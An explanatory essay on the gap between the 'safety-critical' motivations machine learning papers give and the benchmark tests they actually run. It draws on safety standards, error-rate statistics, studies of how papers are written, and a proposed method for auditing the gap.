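# Safety-critical framing in machine learning papers and what the papers evaluate

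## What does "safety-critical" mean, and what would a matching test look like?

In machine learning, programs learn to make predictions from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers in the field publish mostly in short conference papers, which usually open with a reason why the work matters. A common reason is that models now help to steer cars and read medical scans, where a mistake can kill, so we need models that make fewer mistakes or give warning of them. This is safety-critical framing, the practice of justifying research by its use in settings where failure does grave damage. It is also a type of social claim, which is a statement in a research paper about the practical use or social benefit of its method.

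In a typical case, researchers mention medical diagnosis and autonomous driving in the introduction, then propose a new way to train a model and test it on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark, a fixed dataset or task, with a score, on which researchers compare methods. It contains 60,000 colour pictures, each only 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. Four are vehicles (airplanes, automobiles, ships, trucks) and six are animals (birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses). The model learns from 50,000 pictures and then names the class of each of the other 10,000. Its score is the percentage it gets right, and the researchers conclude that their method is better because it scores higher than earlier methods.

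Verification researchers try to prove mathematically that a neural network's answer will stay the same under a given range of changes to its input. Even they test their tools on CIFAR-10 and similarly small datasets, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

Testing a method on small pictures of frogs and trucks has some value for medicine, because a method that works on them may also work on hospital scans. But the experiment alone can't show that it does. How much more evidence is needed depends on what an author commits to by using the word "safety-critical".

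### What safety engineers mean by the word

The National Academies define safety-critical systems as engineered systems whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment. Flight controls, anti-lock brakes, radiation therapy machines and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor all qualify. According to the National Academies, engineers in these fields define risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and they call a system safe when its risk falls below a level that society tolerates. Calling a system safety-critical therefore raises the questions of which harm it could cause, how often, and how often is too often.

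The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large airplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures by their effects. A catastrophic failure would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Its average probability must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, or one in a billion. The limit is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for a hazardous failure, which might kill or badly injure a few people.

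The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the billion comes from. The goal is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and the goal is divided equally among them, each may occur at most once in a billion hours.

With narrow exceptions, the FAA does not accept a design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, even if it meets the 10⁻⁹ limit. It also does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen anyway.

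Carmakers instead use ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from A (least strict) to D (strictest), which determine the safety requirements that apply. According to slides from the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US transport department, the choice of level depends on the severity of the harm, the exposure (how often the vehicle is in situations where the failure would be dangerous) and the controllability (whether the people involved could react in time to avoid harm). A component's failure rate does not affect the choice.

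ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, which leaves out a typical kind of machine learning failure. Its third part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. For example, a classifier can mistake a pedestrian for a shadow while its hardware and code run as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases, where a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities.

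"High-stakes" is a much looser term, with no agreed threshold or standard. Writers apply it to loans, bail, hiring and medical advice as well as to brakes. Software that is unlikely to kill anyone can still do damage, and the textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a social media feed that worsens its users' mental health. The National Academies similarly separate physical harm from wider "AI safety" concerns, including privacy, fairness and inequality, which they call important but outside their scope.

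Machine learning researchers often blur these distinctions. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) reserve "safety" for a whole system and use "dependability" for a single component, such as a trained model. They observe that the machine learning literature often uses "safety" loosely to mean an algorithm's resistance to deliberate attack. "High-stakes" is a weaker claim than "safety-critical", but an author who uses either term should say what harm they have in mind.

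### 97 percent and one in a billion

The National Academies report is the fullest official treatment of the gap between machine learning and safety engineering. A committee of engineers and computer scientists wrote it with funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Its main finding is that the two fields have different methods, standards and cultures that need to be reconciled. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) quotes the committee's chair, University of Pennsylvania engineer George Pappas, as saying that in machine learning "people may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97 percent", while in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹".

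The two figures can't be compared directly because they have different units. An accuracy of 97 percent is a rate per input, with three wrong answers in every hundred images. The committee gives no unit for its 10⁻⁹, but in aviation that figure is a rate per flight hour. To compare them, we need to know how many inputs the system handles in an hour. Suppose a car's camera system classifies ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. At 3 percent error, it gets 1,080 of them wrong every hour. If each wrong answer were a catastrophe, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow about 3 errors in 100 trillion images.

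The National Academies give 97.0 percent as the best accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, and cite a 2019 paper for it. That figure also appears to use a lenient measure, the paper's "top-5" accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true label is among the model's five best guesses. The same model's single best guess was right about 84 percent of the time.

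Most wrong answers are not catastrophes, and the committee doesn't require any image classifier to reach 10⁻⁹ by itself. It says that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close the gap and that engineers have to design the system around a fallible part. They can add radar and laser sensors that work when the camera fails, or have the model output an uncertainty estimate so that the car slows down when the estimate is high.

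### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a model makes no errors at all in a test. How low can we say its true error rate is?

Call the true rate *p*, and suppose the test has *n* trials, each independent of the others. The chance of getting through one trial without an error is 1 − *p*, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

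(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

By the same calculation, a perfect score on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures supports, at best, an upper bound of 3 errors in 10,000 per picture. A bound of 10⁻⁹ per input requires about 3 billion trials without an error. If the target is per hour, it requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous running. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running continuously would need about 340 years.

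The formula also holds only if the trials are independent and come from the conditions of use. Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so a million frames of one street at noon amount to far fewer than a million independent trials. A perfect score on CIFAR-10 bounds the error rate only for pictures like those in CIFAR-10, and adding more such pictures would not bound the error rate for chest X-rays.

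Airplane makers can't run such tests either. The FAA has them show compliance mainly by analysis, with tests where necessary to confirm what a failure would do. The analysis breaks a catastrophe into combinations of lesser failures. In one worked example, two failures have probabilities of 5 in 100,000 and 2.5 in a million over a flight of two and a half hours, and multiplying them gives a 1.25 in 10 billion chance of both. By the rule of three, supporting the smaller of the two failure probabilities would take about 1.2 million trials without a failure, which is a lot of testing but feasible.

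The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so it doesn't work for what ISO calls "dependent failures". For example, fog that blinds a car's camera may also degrade its laser sensor.

A research paper about one component could state what a safe system would rely on that component for, and test that. This is a fairer standard than one in a billion. If a car is meant to slow down whenever the model has low confidence, the relevant measure is how often the model is wrong with high confidence, on the roads and in the weather the car will encounter.

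### Testing the method and testing the use

CIFAR-10 is quite good for comparing models, which is how researchers mostly use it. For a model that scores 95 percent on 10,000 pictures, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish it from a model that scores 97 percent. Problems arise when researchers use the same score to answer a different question.

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), which includes a survey of 200 papers, distinguishes learner-centric from application-centric evaluation. A learner-centric evaluation is meant to show which learning method is better, with no particular use in mind. An application-centric evaluation is meant to predict what will happen when people use a model for a particular purpose, alongside the people and other machines already there. The paper gives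 the example of a drinking glass, where someone who wants to impress the boss with wine and the parent of a toddler would have different ideas of a good one.

The right kind of evaluation depends on what a paper claims. A learner-centric test suits a claim about learning. Safety-critical framing adds a claim about use, which needs either application-centric evidence or an argument that connects the learner-centric results to that use. There has been little research so far on application-centric evaluation of systems that include machine learning, which the National Academies describe as "largely a green field".

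Two terms from the social sciences help describe what goes wrong. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. If a researcher reports "robustness" after testing a model on pictures with faint noise added, construct validity depends on whether resistance to faint noise is what people mean by robustness. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions in which the researcher obtained it. In an example from the National Academies, a racing drone that had learned by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew it once the organisers changed the track slightly. The race had construct validity as a measure of speed on the original track, but its result lacked external validity because it didn't hold on the changed one.

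A researcher who can't measure an outcome may use a surrogate test, which measures something easier instead. Doctors do this when they judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure instead of waiting years to count strokes. They can justify this because earlier trials showed that certain drugs that lower blood pressure also prevent strokes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 could similarly be a surrogate for errors in a clinic, but this would need evidence that methods that do better on CIFAR-10's small pictures also make fewer errors on patients.

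### Four places where a test can miss its claim

The test data may differ from the data a system receives in use. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, told a webinar that training data are often a by-product of ordinary business, unconnected to the setting where the system will be used. He wants data collected to cover that setting, including its weather and lighting, Frueh reports. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set cannot reveal this difference.

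A test's metric may measure the wrong thing. Accuracy weights all errors equally, as Hutchinson and colleagues point out, so a missed tumour counts the same as a false alarm, though the first may lead to a death and the second to a follow-up scan. Accuracy is also an average. Dietterich contrasts machine learning's focus on average-case accuracy with safety engineering's focus on the worst case, especially where a person could be hit.

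Component-level testing examines one part of a system, such as the software that detects pedestrians, while system-level testing examines the whole, such as the car. A result at one level doesn't guarantee the same result at the other. A car may brake in time even though its detector misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds her in the next, or brake too late even though the detector is right in every frame.

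Someone can usually intervene before a model's output causes harm. A doctor may overrule a wrong diagnosis or may trust it against her better judgement, and we can't tell which from the model's accuracy when it works alone. Safety engineers include human reactions in their assessments. In ISO 26262, controllability is about whether a driver, a passenger or a bystander can react in time. The National Academies warn that a human controller may lose track of the situation and miss the signs of a threat. Measuring how often that happens requires an experiment with human participants.

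## How often do papers appeal to high stakes, and is such language growing?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many machine learning papers call their setting "safety-critical" or "high-stakes", or promise "trustworthy" models. Researchers have counted related things, such as appeals to any societal need, papers about safety, and promotional words in general. These counts suggest that most of the influential papers of 2008–09 and 2018–19 did not appeal to any societal need, and that both safety research and promotional language have grown in recent years. We can't tell from them whether safety-critical framing has grown too.

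### Appeals to society in 100 influential papers

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) is the closest reading of how researchers justify their work. It covers the 100 most cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's leading conferences. The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and rated how well the paper connected its research to a social need.

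Sixty-eight papers mentioned no such need. Another 17 stated one without explaining how the work would serve it, 11 gave some explanation, and 4 gave a rigorous one. The study's headline figure of 15 percent combines the last two groups. The standard for "rigorous" was fairly generous. A paper met it if its explanation was as detailed as authors' usual treatment of technical matters, even if the annotators found the argument unconvincing.

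Of the 100 papers in the sample, 32 mentioned a societal need, and 17 of those did not explain how their work connected to it. An appeal to deadly failures would normally count as a societal need, so 32 percent is a rough ceiling on how common safety-critical framing was here. The true figure is probably well below that, because needs such as serving speakers of more languages also count. Birhane and colleagues also found that authors who mentioned real-world uses mostly did so in the introduction and rarely came back to them.

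They also looked for discussion of negative potential, meaning harm that the research itself might cause. One paper discussed it, one mentioned it in passing, and 98 did not mention it. In safety-critical framing, by contrast, authors describe harm that their method would help to prevent.

Two people independently annotated 40 of the papers. Their societal-need ratings had a kappa of 0.60, which is decent agreement for this kind of judgement. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

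The sample is a bigger limitation. The researchers deliberately chose highly cited papers because these shape the field, so the percentages don't describe machine learning papers in general. A widely used training technique can be justified by its usefulness to other researchers, while a small improvement in robustness may depend more on a high-stakes application, such as self-driving cars, for its justification. The sample also ends in 2019, before large language models took over much of the field.

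Slightly different figures from the same study are still in circulation. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few major AI research papers consider negative impacts* (2021) reported that 71 percent of the papers mentioned no societal need and that 3 percent made a rigorous connection to one. Those figures come from a preprint that the researchers posted a year before the published version. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), gives the preprint's five-level rating scheme in full. The lowest level, for papers that did not rigorously justify even their technical method, held one paper, and the levels above it held 71, 16, 9 and 3. For the published version, the researchers dropped the lowest level and rated a few papers higher, so the number that mentioned a societal need rose from 28 to 32 out of 100.

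### Papers about safety

In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) counted papers about machine learning and safety. They suspected that engineers were building machine learning into safety-critical systems faster than anyone was checking the results. Their search of 16 conferences and journals found 140 relevant papers from 2015 to 2020. Of these, 38 put machine learning into safety-critical systems, 36 examined the safety of systems that contain it, and 74 used it to analyse safety, for example by studying accidents at sea. The counts add up to more than 140 because some papers did two of these things.

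The balance varied between research communities:

| Community | Build machine learning into safety-critical systems | Examine the safety of such systems | Use machine learning to analyse safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 14 | 15 | 51 |
| Software engineering | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Machine learning | 23 | 19 | 11 |

Safety researchers and software engineers mostly used machine learning as a tool, while machine learning researchers more often built it into systems. Askarpour and colleagues conclude that the machine learning and software engineering communities tend to ignore how machine learning affects safety. The table only weakly supports this, since 23 and 19 are close, and software engineers examined safety more often than they built systems. The columns also add up to 41, 41 and 76, slightly more than the overall totals of 38, 36 and 74, so a difference of a few papers means little.

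The researchers were surprised that the counts for building and examining were so close, and they suspected a problem with their search. It generally required a paper's title to contain a word such as "safety", "certification", "assurance" or "risk" together with a machine learning term. A paper about steering a car might use none of these safety words, because everyone in that field knows cars can kill. So the researchers searched two transport conferences for machine learning terms alone. At the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, they found no paper in six years that examined the safety of a system containing machine learning. At the International Conference on Intelligent Transportation Systems, they found only a couple, compared with many that used machine learning.

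Selecting papers by title words can also bring in some that don't belong. The 140 include two ICML papers on "safe screening rules", which speed up a statistical calculation by discarding variables that provably can't affect the answer. "Safe" here refers to that guarantee, not to preventing harm to people.

Several surveys report that research on safety is growing. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a review of certification research, found more papers each year, though only 14 proposed a way to certify such a system directly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that the yearly number of AI safety papers had risen since 2016. But machine learning as a whole also grew quickly over those years, so safety papers may be a constant share of the field.

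In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, based only on their titles and abstracts. Papers mainly about AI safety rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. This growth is in work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems, which is how Silva defines AI safety. The study puts research on the robustness or uncertainty of ordinary models in a separate class, which probably contains most of the appeals to cars and medical scans.

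Silva also recorded whether each abstract mentioned harm to people or social groups, even in one sentence. Only 246 of the 2,182 safety papers (11.3 percent) did, compared with 77.8 percent of ethics papers. The share hardly changed as the field grew, from 10.6 percent in 2020–22 to 11.3 percent in 2023–25. Silva did not count general references to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk, so the figure leaves out papers that warned only of human extinction.

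### Promotional words

If papers are making bolder claims in general, appeals to high stakes may be part of that trend. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) argue for writing standards in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*. They measured what they call sensational language in the abstracts of 24,772 NeurIPS papers and found that it rose from 1.10 words per 100 in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. The rate rose more slowly in abstracts outside machine learning on the preprint server arXiv.

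The researchers used an existing scheme that counts nine kinds of word (importance, novelty, rigour, scale, utility, quality, attitude, problem and additional emphasis) and their total. By 2024, novelty words had reached about 2.2 times their 2015 rate, and scale words about 3 times. Some of the increase in scale words may be plain description, since models and datasets did become much larger.

None of these categories measures talk of danger. The nearest is probably "problem", but problem words are very rare. Rangarajan and Krishnan's own abstract scored zero for them, which put it at the 99.3rd percentile of NeurIPS abstracts, so fewer than 1 percent of those abstracts contained any. An author can also write that a wrong diagnosis may kill a patient without using promotional words. The rise in sensational language therefore doesn't show whether safety-critical framing is becoming more or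 less common.

### Separating style from results

Another weakness of counting bold words is that they are sometimes justified, because honest authors will describe their results more strongly if the results improve. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) tried to hold the results fixed and measure only the style. They sampled 8,485 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, another leading conference, including rejected ones.

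For each paper, a language model extracted the methods, experiments and results, leaving out the surrounding narrative. A language model then wrote 30 new abstracts from this material, each in the style of a different persona. The personas ranged from cautious to visionary and included a "Sleep-Deprived PhD Student" and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Because all 30 described the same work at about the same length, they differed mainly in style.

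The researchers next had a language model compare abstracts in pairs and pick the one with the stronger claims. They turned the results into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like a rating system for chess players. Each abstract has a strength π, and the chance that abstract A beats abstract B is

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The score is the logarithm of π. If one abstract scores a point higher than another, it is about 2.7 times as strong and should win about 73 percent of their comparisons. The researchers first ranked the personas against each other in 8,700 comparisons. Then they compared each paper's real abstract with the 30 invented ones for the same paper, which took another 254,550 comparisons. A real abstract that won all 30 of its comparisons would otherwise get an infinite score, so they added a statistical assumption that pulls extreme scores towards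 the middle.

Average scores fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the rise to authors writing with language models. They divided the papers from 2024 and 2025 into ten groups by score and estimated that language models wrote 9.0 percent of the text in the group with the mildest style and 20.9 percent in the group with the strongest. The detection method gave estimates near zero for abstracts from 2017 to 2023 whatever their score, so strong style alone did not raise the estimates. Two-thirds of the language-model personas also wrote more boldly than the original authors, which suggests that language models write more boldly by default.

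This is good evidence of a link, but it is still a correlation, since authors who like bold claims may also be quicker to use language models. The judge was also a language model, and may rate polished machine prose as bolder than a human reader would. To check this, the researchers collected 420 judgements from 42 people with computer science degrees, and the majority judgement matched the model's on 88 percent of pairs. But only 24 of the 69 pairs included a paper's original abstract, while the other 45 compared one persona with another.

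Safety-critical framing would tend to raise a paper's score, since Qiu and colleagues define a stronger style partly by how broadly authors extend the implications of their work and how much they emphasize the challenges it addresses. But claims of novelty also raise the score, so the score alone can't separate the two. Researchers could adapt the method by asking the judge which of two abstracts appeals more to danger. The results would show whether authors now invoke high stakes more often for the same kind of work.

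### What a direct count would need

A simpler count of high-stakes language would be cheap, though deciding what to count is difficult. *NLP for Social Good* (2025) used a language model to sort all 47,078 papers published from 2019 to 2024 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, into areas such as healthcare and misinformation. The model used their titles and abstracts, and the total cost was about $12.

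Measuring growth in high-stakes language requires a fixed set of venues and the total number of papers they published each year. The conferences in Silva's study published 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so a phrase used in a constant share of papers would have appeared in nearly three times as many in 2025. Adding a medical imaging conference halfway through the period would also create a false trend.

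A count of high-stakes language needs to include synonyms. If authors switched from "safety-critical" to "trustworthy", a search for the first phrase would show a decline even if they were making the same appeal. Some appeals contain no standard phrase, such as a statement that a missed obstacle could be fatal. Birhane and colleagues annotated by hand the values that authors express, then tested how well simple programs could reproduce those annotations by looking only at which words occur. The programs did well on accuracy, which authors express in a few predictable words. On most other values they scored about 0.5 or less on a scale where 1 is perfect.

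The hardest part of counting appeals to high stakes is separating a paper's motivation from its topic. Pedestrian detection is a safety-critical topic even if a paper on it never mentions death. A paper that opens with self-driving cars and then tests a general method on CIFAR-10 has a safety-critical motivation but an ordinary topic. Anyone classifying papers would have to record both the topic and the stated motivation of each one.

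Silva's experience suggests that even a related judgement is difficult. After the first screening, a language model rated whether safety or ethics was a side note in each paper, one of its main goals or its primary goal. A second model agreed with the first on whether the concern was more than a side note in 85 percent of papers. But most papers met that bar, so the two would often have agreed by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46. Silva then dropped the papers in which the concern was a side note, which makes sense for a study of topics, but those papers would be among the most interesting for a study of framing.

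Coders should also read introductions, where authors put most of their claims about real-world use. Silva, Rangarajan and Krishnan, and Qiu and colleagues all measured abstracts, but a count based on abstracts alone would probably be too low.

Finally, someone has to check a random sample by hand, because small error rates can swamp a rare category. Let *p* be the true share of papers with safety-critical framing, *s* the share of those that the classifier finds, and *f* the share of other papers that it flags by mistake. The share it reports is then

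*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose that 2 percent of papers appeal to high stakes, and that a classifier finds 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It will report 6.5 percent, more than three times the true share. A hand-checked sample gives estimates of the detection rate *s* and the false-positive rate *f*. If the classifier reports a share *q*, the true share is then (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). The sample has to cover every period in the study, because changes in authors' vocabulary can change the classifier's error rates, which could be mistaken for a change in how often papers appeal to high stakes.

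## How can the gap between motive and test be measured?

To measure the gap, someone has to record each paper's stated purpose and its experiments, then compare them. Even a perfect count of high-stakes language would not show whether authors test what they say matters. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for safety-critical framing across machine learning, but researchers have done parts of it in narrower areas.

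The simplest design sorts motives and tests into the same categories. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) does this for 146 papers on "bias" in language-processing systems, classifying each paper's motivation by the harm it named and its technique by the harm it measured or reduced. Thirty papers named allocational harm, where a system distributes something like credit or jobs unfairly. Only four papers contained a technique for measuring or reducing that harm, so at least 26 of the 30 named it without addressing it.

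The other totals are harder to interpret. Fifty papers had stereotyping as a motive and 58 had a technique for it, but these may not be the same papers, so the similar totals don't show that motives and techniques match. An audit has to compare motive and test within each paper.

### Who would use the system, and how?

*The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023) examines more closely what authors say their work is for. It covers 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking, in which software judges whether statements are true. Misinformation is rarely safety-critical in the engineer's sense, but the papers follow a similar pattern, in which authors describe a serious harm to society and then usually build a classifier.

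The researchers took sentences from each introduction about what the authors did or why, and turned to the abstract if something was missing. They labelled six elements. In a complete account, for example, journalists (the "data actors") use a classifier (the "modelling means") owned by a media company (the "model owner") to decide which statements to check first (the "application means"). The statements come from politicians (the "data subjects"), and the aim is to limit misinformation (the "end"). The researchers then combined the elements into a narrative and noted any support the authors gave for thinking it would work.

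Two of the researchers annotated every paper twice. In the first round they added new labels as needed, and in the second they used a fixed list. Their agreement on the narratives, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.76. As with kappa, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

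| Narrative | What the authors propose | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Vague identification | Detect misinformation, with no account of what happens next | 31% |
| Vague opposition | Fight misinformation, with no account of how | 19% |
| Vague debunking | Produce evidence against false claims, with no clear user | 14% |
| Automated external fact-checking | Replace human fact-checkers | 22% |
| Assisted external fact-checking | Help journalists write fact-checks | 18% |
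| Assisted media consumption | Give readers extra information | 8% |
| Scientific curiosity | Learn about language or misinformation | 8% |
| Assisted knowledge curation | Help maintain sources such as Wikipedia | 7% |
| Assisted internal fact-checking | Help journalists check articles before publication | 4% |
| Automated content moderation | Moderate social media without people | 4% |
| Law enforcement | Detect lies for police or courts | 1% |

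A paper can contain several narratives, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. Overall, 56 percent of papers had at least one vague narrative.

In a 2018 paper, an example of vague identification, Wang and colleagues write that fake news can manipulate important public events, and that we therefore need an automatic detector to reduce the harm. They don't explain what should happen once the detector flags a story. A platform could delete it, attach a warning or pass it to a journalist. Deletion might backfire, since Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite evidence that removing a message from one platform can increase its spread on others. Without knowing which response Wang and colleagues intend, we can't tell what experiment would show that the detector helps.

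A paper with a clear narrative could still use the wrong method. Among papers that aimed to replace human fact-checkers, 81 percent relied on classification and only 31 percent included a search for evidence, although finding and explaining evidence is most of a fact-checker's work. Only 18 percent of the clear narratives cited research to show that the proposed use would work. The figure for vague narratives was zero by definition, because the coding rules treat every vague narrative as unsupported.

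Schlichtkrull and colleagues counted only the uses that authors stated outright, mostly in introductions, so they may have missed any that authors implied or described later. They also recorded the general type of method but did not systematically record the test data or the metric.

### What do the papers test?

Hutchinson and colleagues recorded what papers tested but not what motivated them. Half of the 200 papers they studied came from ACL, a language-processing conference, in 2017–21. The other 100 were on computer vision: 75 from the CVPR conference in 2019–21 and 25 from MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, in 2021. All but five of the 200 papers evaluated a model.

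Of those 195 papers, 175 (90 percent) used test data from the same source as the training data. Only 53 (27 percent) used any other test data, and that count probably overstates how many tested a model under new conditions, because it includes comparisons with human reference translations. All 25 medical imaging papers used test data from the same source as their training data, and only four also used other data.

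Accuracy was the most common type of metric, used in 76 papers. Another 74 papers used F-scores or similar measures of overlap, which penalise a missed case and a false alarm equally. Thirty-one papers (16 percent) reported whether differences were statistically significant, and 26 (13 percent) gave error bars or another measure of variation. The researchers also observed, without giving a count, that authors typically did not analyse their model's errors or show concrete examples of its behaviour.

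They then asked what someone must assume to treat high accuracy as evidence that a model is fit for use. They inferred six assumptions, which authors rarely state, and illustrated them with an imaginary app that helps blind people identify the groceries in their pantries.

| Assumption | A question it leaves out for the grocery app |
|---|---|
| Only the model's consequences matter | Did blind people take part in the design? |
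| We can ignore the context | Can the user ask a person when the model is unsure? |
| Inputs stop mattering once the model has made its prediction | Does the model misidentify uncommon products more often? |
| Numbers can capture every effect | How should we count the dignity that comes with independence? |
| All errors are equally bad | Does the app confuse pasta shapes, or foods that cause dangerous allergies? |
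| The test data resemble the data in use | Do the test photographs look like those that blind people take? |

Authors who say that their model will make diagnosis safer need all of these assumptions, or evidence that replaces them, but most are unnecessary for showing only that one learning method is better than another. The study did not record which papers claimed to make diagnosis safer, so the 90 percent figure is not a rate of mismatch.

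### Scoring exaggeration automatically

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compare papers' claims with their evidence. Eight models picked out 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, then voted on which sentences, figures and tables elsewhere in each paper supported each claim. Each model then scored the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), first from the paper alone and then with each peer reviewer's comments. Adding the reviews raised the scores slightly, by 0.028 on average.

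The researchers also trained smaller models on the individual scores, then compared the models' scores for claims in other papers with each claim's average score. Training raised the best smaller model's agreement from 0.32 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. To see whether that model responded to wording, they rewrote the claim for one real finding several ways while keeping the evidence fixed. A version with "formally prove" scored 0.85, and one with "observations suggest" scored 0.1.

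To check the automated scores against human judgement, two evaluators with PhD-level training rated only 30 claims. Their ratings agreed with the automated scores at an alpha of 0.62, which James and colleagues call substantial but which is below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. The score of 0.58 measures agreement with other language models, so it doesn't show how well the trained model would match people. The sample was also unusual because the researchers kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score.

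The bigger problem with using RIGOURATE to measure safety-critical framing is that its instructions for finding claims exclude background and context, such as the sentence "a missed tumour can be fatal". Authors could open with cancer patients, test on CIFAR-10, describe the CIFAR-10 results accurately and get a low score for exaggeration. A similar checker in *Do Methods Support the Claims?* (Ballakuraya, Mahyari and Srinivasan, 2026) covers only claims of novelty. Qiu and colleagues wrote a prompt for a model to rate overclaiming in a whole abstract from 1 to 10. That would include the motive, but a high score could equally come from an exaggerated claim about accuracy.

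### How to audit safety-critical framing

An audit could combine these designs in five steps.

1. Fix the venues, years and definitions in advance, then draw a random sample of papers and keep those with safety-critical framing. Highly cited papers, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues used, may not be typical.
2. Extract the named use. Coders copy the sentences where the authors appeal to high stakes, and record the harm, who would suffer it, who would act on the model's output and what they would do. They leave blank anything the authors don't state.
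3. Describe a matching test before reading the experiments. Otherwise coders may lower their standard to fit whatever the authors did.
4. Read the whole paper and code how well the data, the metric, the system level and the participants fit that description. Coders should also note any evidence the authors give that a surrogate test predicts the outcome they care about.
5. Have a second person code the papers independently, and measure agreement.

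Reading the whole paper matters because authors may qualify their claims later. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate the strength of claims in different parts of journal articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion.

For the last step, Krippendorff's alpha is

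α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the observed rate of disagreement and *D*ₑ is the rate we would expect by chance. Suppose two coders read 100 papers. They agree that 80 have a mismatch and 5 do not, and they disagree about 15, so *D*ₒ is 0.15. Of their 200 labels in total, 175 are "mismatch" and 25 are "match". Two labels drawn at random from this pool would differ about 22 percent of the time, so α is 1 − 0.15/0.22, or about 0.32. As with the two models in Silva's study, the coders agree on 85 percent of papers, but mostly by chance. An auditor with this result should tighten the definitions and code again.

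In a much larger sample, a language model could do the first reading. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used one to classify 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law, by whether each abstract drew its conclusion about the models tested or about "AI" in general. To estimate the model's error rate, they both coded a smaller set without seeing each other's answers, and used the 231 papers in the final set to correct the result. After correction, an estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts generalised to "AI". A language model settled the two coders' disagreements under Gringras's direction, so the check was not fully independent of machines.

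### A worked example

Here is an invented abstract:

> Neural networks increasingly read chest X-rays, where a missed case of pneumonia can be fatal. Such safety-critical uses require models that cope with noisy images. We propose SteadyNet, a training method that makes image classifiers less sensitive to noise. On CIFAR-10 with added noise, SteadyNet raises accuracy from 81 to 86 percent.

The named use is reading chest X-rays, and the harm is a missed case of pneumonia, which the patient would suffer. The paper doesn't state who would act on the output, so a coder should leave this blank rather than assume it is a radiologist.

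| | A matching test | The authors' test | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Chest X-rays with the noise that hospital equipment produces | Small pictures of animals and vehicles with added noise | Does not fit |
| Metric | Share of pneumonia cases missed, at a stated rate of false alarms | Overall accuracy | Does not fit |
| System level | The whole process from scan to diagnosis | The classifier alone | Does not fit |
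| Participants | Doctors, if the model advises them | None | Cannot tell |

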